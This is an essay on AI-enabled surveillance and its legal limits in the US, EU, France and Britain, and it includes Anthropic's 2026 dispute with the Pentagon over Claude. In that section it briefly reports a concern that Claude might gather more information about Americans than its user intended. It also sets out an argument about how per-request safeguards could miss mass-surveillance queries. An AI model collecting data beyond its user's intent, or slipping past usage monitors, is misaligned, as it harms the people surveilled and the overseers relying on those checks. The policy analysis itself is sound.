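The National Security Agency's phone records programme shows how little has to change for existing records to be used for mass surveillance. Phone companies already kept the records for their own purposes, and the programme rested on a new, secretly approved reading of the word "relevant". Nobody outside the approval process had to vote on that reading or even hear of it.

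The rules for searching the records were just as easy to change. Analysts could at first search three steps out from a suspect's number, to its contacts, their contacts and the contacts of those. In January 2014 President Obama cut the limit to two steps. If every number had 100 contacts, three steps would reach about a million people and two would reach about 10,000. The database stayed the same, and a later president could have restored the third step just as quickly.

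ACLU and CDT (2026) raised a similar concern in a brief to the federal appeals court in Washington. They described how much data the US military and other agencies already collect and the dangers of applying AI tools to it. Agencies therefore already have some of the capacity for mass surveillance, even without buying new cameras.

Defenders of deployment rules can reply that the law eventually ended the phone programme. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the statute had never authorised it, and Congress stopped the bulk collection the same year. This is only partly reassuring, because by then the programme had run for years, and the public had learned of it through Edward Snowden's leak.

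Supporters of restricting the technology have a better reply, based on what a new government would inherit. Software is the easy part of a surveillance network to add, as Hong Kong showed. A ban on the software would leave the cameras, their connections and the stored footage in place, and the new government could repeal the ban along with any other restrictions. Rules that keep a network small, or keep private cameras disconnected from it, remove more of the surveillance capacity. Deleting footage works best, because reinterpreting a statute cannot bring it back.

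The argument from standing capacity is therefore a strong reason to forbid some networks but a weak one to restrict face recognition software. It also needs some limit, since passport photographs and phone masts are standing capacity too, and hardly anyone would give them up because a future government might misuse them.

### What the city bans did

San Francisco's supervisors voted 8–1 in May 2019 to stop city departments from using face recognition, and more than a dozen other American cities followed. These bans are strict rules on deployment, so they cannot show whether a government could suppress the technology itself.

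San Francisco's wording was too broad in one respect, because it covered the phones that city employees unlocked with their faces. The supervisors amended it within months to allow these phones.

Police did not always obey the bans. Washington Post reporters found in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other forces to run at least five searches for them, none of which produced a match. A police spokesman said the requests violated the ordinance, but the city imposed no penalty. In Austin, Texas, which restricted the technology in 2020, officers had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force.

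These are minimum figures, but they are low. Police in Detroit, which has fewer residents than either city and permits face recognition, ran about 100 searches in 2023 alone. The bans probably prevented most of the searches officers would otherwise have made, even with hardly any enforcement. They may also have left some crimes unsolved, but nobody has measured this.

New Orleans banned face recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, with murders rising, the council relaxed the ban so that police could request searches when investigating violent crime. From early 2023, officers also received live alerts on their phones from Project NOLA, a non-profit group that used more than 200 of its own cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that the alerts had contributed to dozens of arrests and that the police had left these cases out of the reports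 they were required to give the council. The police chief had paused the alerts a month earlier.

Other forces use software that does not analyse faces. In May 2025, MIT Technology Review reported on Track, a Veritone product that follows people through recorded video by their build, hair, clothing and accessories. It had about 400 customers, including police departments and universities, and Veritone had designed it with restrictions on face recognition in mind.

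| What happened | Where | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Officers asked another force to search | San Francisco, Austin | Penalties and a record of every request |
| A private group sent alerts to the police | New Orleans | A rule covering results from any source, with outside checks |
| Software followed clothing and build | Forces that use Track | A rule covering automated tracking by any feature |
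| Politicians relaxed or lifted the ban | New Orleans, Virginia | Better wording would not have helped |

Only the spread of Track is clear evidence against narrow wording. San Francisco's ordinance already barred officers from getting face recognition results from others, so the problem there was enforcement. Looser rules would have had the same problem, because an officer who ignores a ban may well ignore a warrant requirement.

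Broader bans would close some of these gaps but would also prevent some beneficial uses. In 2020, Portland, Oregon, went further than most cities by also barring private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public. A ban on tracking people by any feature would go further still, but unless it contained an exception, it would also stop the police from searching a city's footage for a kidnapped child in a red coat.

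Hartzog and Selinger can fairly answer that no American government has tried the ban they propose. Under a nationwide ban, San Francisco's officers would have had no neighbouring force to ask, and Project NOLA could not lawfully have run its watchlist. But software that tracks people by their clothing would still have been legal, and a national ban could be repealed after a rise in crime, just as a local one could.

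### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can withhold a technology without waiting for a law. Hartzog wanted Amazon to stop selling face recognition to governments. EFF, a digital rights group, notes that Amazon, Microsoft and IBM stopped building it for the police, at least temporarily. The most important test of such refusals so far has involved Anthropic's AI model Claude and the Pentagon, which the US government now calls the Department of War.

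*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the department asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The company also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

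Anthropic was willing to sell, so its limit on surveillance worked like a deployment rule written into a contract. The company had no practical way to enforce the rule, because it could not see the department's prompts and could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery.

The Pentagon objected to the principle. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, complained that the terms would bind the department more tightly than the law did. He also said Anthropic's leaders had told him officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of technology that a mission depends on. Patel admires Anthropic's refusal but agrees that the department could reasonably have declined the contract, because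 no army wants to depend on a company that might cut it off.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law. The first measure would treat the company as a danger to national security, and the second would treat it as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

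OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Barak describes it on Windows on Theory as ruling out domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of commercially available data about Americans. OpenAI would not work with the department's intelligence agencies for now, and its leaders promised to announce any change. It could also build in its own safeguards and place engineers with the customer. The contract did not rule out mass surveillance of foreigners, and it did not involve the FBI or the immigration authorities. Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo.

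Barak thinks the safeguards need not be perfect, because mass surveillance takes many requests. If they caught only one improper request in 100, a programme that made 1,000 would escape notice about four times in 100,000. This assumes the misses are independent, which is doubtful for cameras. A request to describe the people in a frame looks the same whether the operator is looking for a lost child or recording everyone, so a safeguard that checked requests one by one could miss all 1,000. OpenAI would need to look at the pattern of requests, and Barak acknowledges that abuse is harder to detect in classified work.

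### The court rulings so far

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different statutes. The district court in California ruled on 27 August 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. It also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the procurement law he relied on. The court stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another vendor. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

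The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered the designation under the other statute, a 2018 supply-chain security law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, citing the active military conflict, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk.

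On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed as ongoing in mid-November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

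These cases concern how far the government may go against a supplier that refuses its terms, and do not settle which kinds of AI surveillance are lawful. Anthropic argues in its petition that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the ruling stands, a smaller vendor with the same objections would have good reason to drop them.

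### Whether refusal can hold back surveillance

Patel doubts that companies' refusals can hold back surveillance for long, even if the courts protect the companies. He argues that open models will catch up, which is also his reason against restricting the technology. He supposes on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the best closed models will be capable of mass surveillance in early 2027 and open ones by late 2027 or 2028.

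For cameras, his date is probably too cautious. The small open models that Cavasin and colleagues tested could already pick out some incidents, and agencies can identify faces and number plates without a language model. The Pentagon did not need to wait for open models either. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

Refusal could delay other kinds of surveillance for longer. Identifying a protest's organisers from footage, phone records and purchases is much harder than describing a frame, so an agency would gain more from the best closed models. By Patel's dates, the delay would still be only about a year. That is enough time for a legislature to pass a law if it wants to, but refusal would not make it act.

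Patel values Anthropic's refusal mainly because it helps establish a norm against mass surveillance. OpenAI, a competitor that took the work, also excluded domestic mass surveillance in its contract, which gives this view some support, although OpenAI might have done so anyway. A norm among suppliers does not constrain an agency that runs a downloaded model on its own computers, because no supplier is involved to object.

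## Deployment rules in the European Union, France and the United Kingdom

A police force that runs a downloaded model does not need a supplier's consent, but it must still obey the law on how it uses the model. The European Union forbids police to use live face recognition in public places, with a few exceptions. France has tested video analytics under a temporary law that prohibited face recognition. British police already use live face recognition on the street, and the government said in November 2026 that it would write a law to govern its use.

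### What the EU bans

The EU's ban is in Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act and took effect on 2 February 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which draws on the European Commission's guidelines, explains that the ban applies only if four conditions all hold:

- The system identifies people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. The data can come from a person's gait or voice as well as their face.
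- It works in real time or with only a minor delay.
- The public can enter the space. A shopping centre or a stadium counts, even if it has a private owner and visitors need a ticket.
- The police, or somebody acting for them, use the system for law enforcement.

| Situation | Does the ban apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Police compare everyone on a high street with a watchlist | Yes, unless an exception covers it | All four conditions hold |
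| A supermarket looks for known shoplifters on its own behalf | No | It is not acting for the police |
| Police search last week's station footage for a face | No | The search is not in real time |
| Police software follows a red coat from camera to camera | No | A coat is not biometric data |
| A company sells live recognition software to a police force | No | The ban covers only use |

Other laws still apply in these cases. The supermarket, for instance, must comply with the EU's general data protection law, which restricts the processing of biometric data. National law can also affect whether the ban applies. Some member states treat the search for a missing person as an administrative matter rather than a criminal one, and according to the Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover such searches there.

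The ban on live recognition in Article 5 is a deployment rule because it covers only use. A vendor may therefore sell the software to a police force that has no legal power to use it. Most of the other prohibitions in Article 5, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, also forbid companies to put a system on the market.

### The exceptions and how police obtain permission

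The Act allows member states to permit live recognition for three purposes. Police may use it to search for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent an imminent threat to someone's life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for a suspect if the offence is on a list in the Act and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. The list includes murder, rape and armed robbery, but not shoplifting.

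Having a permitted purpose is only the start. If detectives believed that kidnappers were taking a girl through one of three railway stations, they would have to go through these steps:

1. Check that their country has passed a law allowing live recognition for abduction victims.
2. Assess how the search would affect people's fundamental rights, and register the system in an EU database. In an emergency, they can register it afterwards.
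3. Get approval for this particular search from a judge or an independent authority, which must limit its duration, its area and the people it covers. In an emergency, they can start first and ask within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they have to stop and delete everything.
4. Use the software only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and take no action against anyone on the basis of its output alone.
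5. Notify the national data protection authority and the authority that supervises AI products.

Under the AI Act, police need a specific target and a separate approval for each search. The Croydon pilot could hardly have met these conditions. The Met used a general watchlist on 24 occasions, and one of the people it arrested had missed a court date in 2004.

### Which countries have passed a law

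In a member state that passes no law, the ban applies without exceptions. States that want to use the exceptions must specify in law which purposes and offences the exceptions will cover and who approves each search. States may also adopt stricter rules than the Act's. The Future of Privacy Forum expects practice to vary between countries, partly because each country's criminal law determines which offences carry a long enough sentence to qualify.

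It is hard to establish how many EU member states have authorised police to use real-time remote biometric identification. States must send their rules to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them, but Article 5 of the AI Act does not require the Commission to publish a list, and its annual reports will contain only aggregated figures. Denmark and Ireland have treaty opt-outs on policing, so the Act's ban on this use does not bind Danish police and binds Irish police only in some circumstances.

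Hungary has the best-known national law that seems to conflict with the ban. In March 2025 it allowed police to use face recognition to identify people at prohibited assemblies, including Pride marches. Attending one was a minor offence punishable by a fine, so live recognition could not qualify under the exception for serious crimes. If police instead photographed an assembly and searched for the faces afterwards, the ban would not apply.

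### Scraped photographs and software that infers ethnicity

The Act also regulates sellers in some cases. Article 5(1)(e) forbids anyone to sell or use a system that builds a face recognition database by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV footage. The ban applies regardless of who the customer is or what they want the database for, so it is a technology restriction.

The wording covers software that creates or expands such a gallery but does not mention searching an existing one. Data protection law fills part of this gap. Dutch and Italian regulators have imposed large fines on Clearview AI, an American company that built a gallery of scraped photographs. The Dutch regulator also rejected the argument that an interest in fighting crime made the processing lawful.

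The Act also prohibits selling or using software that infers a person's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data. A vendor could not lawfully sell a European police force the Uyghur classifier that Chinese police asked for. The Act exempts the sorting of images that the police acquired lawfully. Its recitals give the harmless example of sorting by hair or eye colour, but a court may eventually have to decide how much further the exception goes.

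The EU recently took a middle course with another dual-use product. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bars companies from selling tools intended for this purpose, or tools that can foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards, but still allows them to develop the underlying capability. A similar rule for live recognition could bar vendors from selling police any software that starts without a code from the judge who approved the search.

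### Searches of recorded footage and the 2026 postponement

The Act classes retrospective recognition as high-risk, so police may use it if they meet certain duties. Under Article 26, police searching for a suspect or a convicted person must get approval within 48 hours from a judge or another authority whose decision binds them. They do not need approval to identify a potential suspect for the first time from facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption covers much of what detectives want the software for, such as identifying a suspect from footage of a shop robbery. Article 26 also forbids untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person.

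None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that moved the date to 2 December 2027. The EU says technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. The ban on live recognition stayed in force.

The delay is longer for systems already in use. If a police force installs a search tool before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the force has until 2 August 2030 to comply. The Act already had this 2030 deadline, but the Omnibus gives agencies another 16 months to install systems that qualify for it.

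The postponed rules also include duties that would make live recognition safer. Two trained people would have to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national law can exempt the police. Vendors would have to design identification systems to record when they are used and which database they search.

In the meantime, European police still need a legal basis for retrospective searches. An EU directive on police data allows them to process biometric data to identify someone only where this is strictly necessary and the law authorises it. But the directive does not require a judge's approval for each search.

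The EU has therefore put its strictest rule on live recognition, although Sampson considers retrospective recognition more intrusive. The Act's recitals justify the stricter rule on the grounds that a live match has an immediate effect and leaves little opportunity to check it. The evidence on wrongful arrests weighs against this ranking, since the Americans who spent months in jail were there because of unchecked searches of recorded images.

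### France's Olympic trial

A French law of 19 May 2023 allowed a trial of software that analysed live video, but only to protect sporting, recreational and cultural events that were particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. The law was due to expire on 31 March 2025. It excluded face recognition and other biometric identification, though critics and vendors disagreed about how easily someone could add these features to the software.

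A decree of August 2023, summarised by the Sénat, listed the eight events the software could detect: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, entry into a forbidden area, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, excessive crowd density and fires. Trained staff had to check each alert before anyone acted on it. According to the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, operators could keep recordings of alerts for a year.

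The national railway company, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, which helps explain why operators wanted to try algorithmic analysis. The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), gives that figure and reports results from SNCF, the Paris transport company RATP, the Paris police and the city of Cannes.

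| Event | Operator and period | Alerts | False alarms | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into a forbidden area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 | 21% |
| Entry into a forbidden area | SNCF, six events | 893 | 233 | 26% |
| Excessive crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 | 12% |
| Excessive crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 | 10% |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 | 78% |
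| Abandoned object | SNCF, six events | 629 | 423 | 67% |
| Wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The software was good at detecting when someone had crossed a line or a place was crowded, but much worse at identifying objects and whether they belonged there. It reported benches, puddles, cleaning machines and sometimes people sitting still, particularly homeless people, as abandoned luggage. Of SNCF's 270 alerts for abandoned objects during the Olympics, 102 were technically correct, but 81 of those were for cleaning equipment and only 21 were worth checking.

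Fire detection was poor because the software confused flames with headlights, illuminated signs and sunlit fountains. In Cannes, it once mistook the pavement for a person who had fallen. The Paris police dropped fall detection before the Games because the software flagged almost anything the size of a person. At the Cannes film festival, the weapons detector reacted to outstretched arms and people scratching their noses, and missed some of the guns police officers were carrying. It did better at the Christmas market, where the cameras were lower and the vendor had more time to adjust the settings.

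The table covers false alerts but not missed events. Counting missed events would have required someone to watch the same footage independently, which operators seldom did. The crowd-movement results are especially uninformative because operators often set the threshold so high that almost nothing could trigger an alert. RATP received no crowd-movement alerts during the Olympics.

Very few alerts led to action. RATP received 2,085 alerts during the Olympics and passed 14 to its security control room, about one in 150. The Paris police credited the software with one intervention, when it detected someone entering a restricted area. SNCF credited it with three during the Olympics and one during the Paralympics. In Cannes, the film festival alone produced 37,194 alerts, but no officer went to the scene for any of them. Officers checked one alert at the Christmas market in person and found a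 blunt replica sword.

The committee called the operational benefit limited but real. The Games were an awkward test of the software because the many officers present would have noticed most problems anyway. Martineau and Peu (2025) report in *Le bilan des Jeux de Paris 2024*, a parliamentary review, that 30,000 police and gendarmes were on duty each day, along with 10,000 soldiers. The software was more useful near one Olympic site, where it covered a large area of an uninhabited island that had no permanent patrols. This suggests that it would be more useful in ordinary places with few staff, but the 2023 law did not allow it there.

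### Whether the French trial shows function creep

The end date interrupted the trial. Parliament first tried to extend the trial through a transport security law, but in April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck out that clause because it was unrelated to the rest of the bill, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Contribution extérieure* (2025). The government then put an extension to 2027 into a bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics. The Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025) records deputies still debating the extension more than eight months after the original law expired.

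The extension appears to have passed, since amendments to a later bill would change the year in the 2023 law from 2027 to 2030. Of those published by the Assemblée nationale, one would keep the trial's original purposes, and another would let operators use the software in certain buildings and places without a major event. These amendments are only proposals, so 2027 is the safer date to rely on.

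Function creep means extending a system to purposes other than those for which it was approved. The trial is a poor example by that definition. Martineau and Peu found no significant abuse, although officials sometimes published their authorisations too late and told the public too little. Extending the trial does not give it a new purpose. Martineau and Peu also recommended using the same software to prevent terrorism in stations on ordinary days. That would not be a new purpose either, although the software would monitor many more people.

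Two proposals to widen the use of video analytics are better examples of function creep. Lahmar reports in *Prolonger l'expérimentation de la VSA est inefficace et liberticide !* that a Senate committee voted to let local public employees use the software, which the 2023 law had reserved for police, firefighters and transport security staff. The Assemblée nationale has also considered a bill to let shops use video analytics. If Parliament allows software approved for preventing terrorism to be used to detect shoplifters, that will be function creep, even if deputies vote for it openly.

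One deputy told the Assembly in December 2025 that towns had already bought AI video-analysis software, although the law permitted its use only for major events. The evaluation committee also found many projects of doubtful legality that predated the 2023 law.

The results had little influence on the extension. Martineau and Peu argued that it was too early either to adopt the software permanently or to abandon it, because the trial had been short and the Games unusual. That is fair, but the same argument could be made after any inconclusive trial, and it can be used to extend a temporary law for years. France could have avoided this by deciding beforehand what results would justify an extension, such as a maximum share of false alarms for each type of event. It could then have dropped fire and fall detection and kept testing the rest.

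Lahmar, a left-wing deputy who opposes the software, also complains that members of the government have publicly said they want face recognition. Roux predicted before the Games that the trial would lead towards it. The law still excludes face recognition, so her prediction has not come true, but it is too early to say she was wrong.

### The law British police rely on

Britain has no statute written for police face recognition. Parliament has set rules for taking and keeping DNA and fingerprints, as the Home Office notes in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*. For face recognition, police instead rely on their general common-law power to prevent and detect crime. Human rights, data protection and equality law limit that power, as do the surveillance camera code and each force's own policy.

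The Court of Appeal considered whether this was enough in *Bridges*, decided in August 2020. Ed Bridges said that South Wales Police had scanned his face in a Cardiff shopping street in 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018. He won on three points:

- The force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom they put on a watchlist and where they used the cameras, so the interference with Bridges's privacy was not "in accordance with the law".
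- Its data protection assessment was deficient, because it wrongly assumed that the scans did not breach the right to privacy.
- It had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its equality duty required.

He lost on proportionality because the court thought the benefits of the two deployments outweighed their small effect on him. It did not say that police needed a new statute, so forces could keep using the cameras if they wrote tighter policies. As a result, the organisation that operates the cameras also writes the most specific rules on when it may use them.

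The Met's policy of September 2024 was the next to reach court. Shaun Thompson, whom police had wrongly stopped outside a London station, brought the case with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The software had confused Thompson with his brother, who was on the watchlist, and officers threatened to arrest Thompson when he refused to give his fingerprints, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. Brothers who look alike are about the hardest case for face recognition, but officers could have confirmed who Thompson was by checking his identity documents.

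Thompson and Carlo argued that the policy still left officers too free to choose when, where and against whom to use live recognition. The High Court rejected this argument on 21 April 2026 and found that the policy complied with the rights to privacy, expression and assembly, as Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* reports. Page (2026) notes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the challenge was narrow and left significant questions open. The judges had to decide whether the Met's rules were clear and foreseeable enough, and a policy can meet that test while still allowing far more scanning than Parliament would have chosen.

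### The British plan of November 2026

On 4 November 2026 the UK government announced that it would replace what the Home Office calls a "vast patchwork" with a specific law. The law would let police use face recognition only if its use was proportionate and "intelligence led", meaning that officers believed wanted people could be in the area. It would also require independent testing of any such technology for bias by age, gender and race.

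A new watchdog would advise on standards and check whether police forces followed them. In extreme cases, it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The government would also write a statutory code of practice for the police and a separate code for businesses, including shops. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the law would cover other public bodies as well as the police, and "similar technologies" as well as face recognition.

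This would still be much more permissive than the EU's law.

| | EU AI Act | British plan |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Forbidden unless national law makes an exception | Permitted within limits |
| When police may use live recognition | For three listed purposes | When officers believe wanted people could be nearby |
| Approval of each use | A judge or an independent authority | The announcement does not mention one |
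| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No |

The phrase "could be nearby" needs a tighter definition, because officers with a long enough watchlist could honestly believe that someone on it could be near almost any busy street. Unless the planned law requires intelligence about particular people and a particular place, it would not prevent a scan like the one in Norwich in March 2026, which found one wanted person among 50,000 faces.

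The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said she would not expect the police to use facial recognition over an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. That is reassuring only if the statute sets a minimum level of seriousness for offences, as the AI Act does, and the announcement does not mention one.

Bias testing is a clear improvement, since the lack of it was one reason South Wales Police lost in court in 2020. But the gap in error rates between groups depends partly on the threshold and the watchlist, so testers should use the settings officers use on the street as well as testing the algorithm in a laboratory. The Home Office says its new algorithm for retrospective searches is "without bias", but NIST still finds differences between groups in most of the algorithms it tests, so the government should publish the size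 of any remaining gap.

### Objections and what is not yet law

Big Brother Watch's *Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) objects that face recognition has spread through police forces and businesses without specific legislation. The government's timing supports this objection, since it put £11 million into tripling the number of live recognition vans before Parliament had seen the bill that would govern them. Privacy groups also call the cameras indiscriminate because they scan everyone who walks past. The planned safeguards would limit how often this happens, but the cameras would still scan every passer-by when in use.

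JUSTICE, a law reform charity, wants the law to cover any technology that the police use to identify, classify, monitor or profile people. That would include software that follows people by their clothes. JUSTICE also wants the law to apply to local councils and the tax and benefits authorities.

Such broad wording suits safeguards, but Ohm's case for specific permissions applies to the bill's powers, because the Home Office wants the framework to help the police adopt new surveillance technologies. The law could apply the safeguards to everything on JUSTICE's list and still authorise each technique separately.

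William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of these technologies. He supports the plan but says it lacks detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality, which safeguards will be in the statute and which in the code, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise. He also asks how the code will be enforced for businesses. Enforcement matters because shops can share watchlists, and an innocent customer on one may struggle to find out who added them.

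Webster has seen police forces use live recognition in different ways, so national standards would be useful even if they were no stricter than the Met's policy. But on 17 November he was still waiting for the government to introduce the Police Reform Bill in Parliament. The new offence-free test, the watchdog, its power to seek injunctions and both codes are still proposals. Until Parliament passes them, British police can continue under the existing law and their own policies.

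The bill would apply to England and Wales. Scotland has had a statutory code on police biometrics since 2022, and its police had not used live facial recognition when the plan came out, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition*. The commissioner supports using it in future, mainly to protect women and children from violent men. Police in England and Wales have already used the technology, but Scotland could still have detailed rules in place before its first deployment.

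## Courts and statutes in the United States

The United States has no national statute on police camera networks. The main limits come from state law and from the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which applies only if the police have carried out a "search". Until recently, nearly every court held that looking up a car's past movements was not a search. A Supreme Court ruling on phone records reopened the question in June 2026, and trial judges have since ruled both ways.

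### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches (Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). Since *Katz* (1967), the police have conducted a search if they intrude on something a person tries to keep private and society accepts that expectation of privacy as reasonable. To search, they usually need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause. If they search without one, the defendant can ask the court to exclude the evidence. The Fourth Amendment does not restrict police conduct that is not a search, so it does not stop an officer from looking somebody up out of curiosity in that case.

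In *Knotts* (1983), police used a beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because anyone could see a car on a public road. It added that different principles might apply if the police adopted dragnet surveillance. A year later, in *Karo*, the Court held that using a beeper to learn what was inside a private home was a search. After *Knotts*, the police could assume for almost three decades that movements on public roads were not private.

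### From GPS to aerial photographs

That assumption weakened in 2012 with *Jones*, the case about 28 days of GPS tracking. The Court ruled against the police because they had trespassed on the car by attaching the device. But five justices wrote or joined separate opinions saying that tracking someone for so long invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy, even though the car had been in public throughout.

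*Carpenter* (2018) involved records of the phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", and that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. A phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices. Phone companies keep these records on everyone, so the police can choose a suspect today and look up where he was last month. The Court said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras.

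The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and three other states, applied *Carpenter* to aerial surveillance in 2021. Baltimore's police had hired a company to photograph about 90% of the city from planes for some 12 hours a day, and the company kept the images for 45 days. People appeared only as blurred dots. A closely divided court held that looking through the images without a warrant probably violated the Fourth Amendment, because officers could follow a dot and use other information to work out who the person was.

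The Baltimore ruling is the most useful precedent for opponents of camera networks. The court ruled against the aerial surveillance programme even though its planes recorded people only when they were outdoors and did not fly at night or in some bad weather.

### *Chatrie* and what it left undecided

In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police had no suspect, so they got a geofence warrant, which required Google to hand over data on every phone within 150 metres of the credit union at about that time. Google supplied anonymous records for 19 people, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

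In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the police had conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's location records from Google. These records were more precise than the phone-mast data in *Carpenter*. They located a phone to within about 20 metres and recorded its position roughly 720 times a day, compared with 101 times a day in *Carpenter*.

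The government argued that two hours of data were too little to count. Justice Elena Kagan replied that two hours could reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. She also wrote that the Fourth Amendment has never applied only when an intrusion "goes too far". A two-hour limit does little to protect people if officers can pick any two hours from a record of everything.

The Court also declined to apply the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s that people lose their privacy in records they hand to a company such as a bank. Chatrie had switched on Google's location feature, but Kagan did not think this meant he had shared his movements in any normal sense.

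The justices left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid, and whether prosecutors could use the evidence anyway because officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the good-faith exception will apply, in which case Chatrie would gain nothing from his victory. According to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026), the Fourth Circuit was arranging to hear argument in October.

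Whether geofence warrants are valid matters for cameras too. An officer using Norfolk's plate readers can retrieve every car that one camera photographed during a chosen period, which is much like drawing a geofence around the camera. If courts decide that querying plate readers is a search, they will also have to decide whether any warrant can cover a query about everyone who drove past.

*Chatrie* did not settle the legal status of cameras, and both sides can cite it. Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because the surveillance there was "confined to public roads", whereas phones follow people indoors. Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* relies on this passage because plate readers photograph only vehicles on the road. The privacy law blog TeachPrivacy reads the ruling as confirming that people can keep a reasonable expectation of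 privacy in public.

The voting is another reason for caution. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who cast the sixth vote, agreed with the result because he thought the records were Chatrie's own "papers or effects", like a diary. A driver would struggle to claim a police camera's photographs of her car as her own.

### Norfolk

In January 2026, five months before *Chatrie*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia issued the most detailed ruling on plate readers, *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*. Two residents had sued the city over its 176 Flock cameras, which stood in 75 clusters. The court ruled for the city.

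The judge concluded that the cameras could not reconstruct the whole of someone's movements. They had photographed the plaintiffs' cars two or three times a day on average. On days with several photographs, these were typically miles and about 45 to 50 minutes apart. The judge calculated that *Carpenter* involved 30 to 50 times as many location points. He accepted that a network could become intrusive enough to violate the Constitution, but on whether Norfolk's had done so, he wrote that the answer was "not today".

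The judge also emphasised how little of the road network the cameras covered. Norfolk has more than nine million feet of road and about one camera cluster for every 23 miles of it. That ratio understates what the police can learn, because they put cameras at busy junctions, motorway ramps and the main routes into the city, where a camera records far more of the city's travel than it would on a quiet side street.

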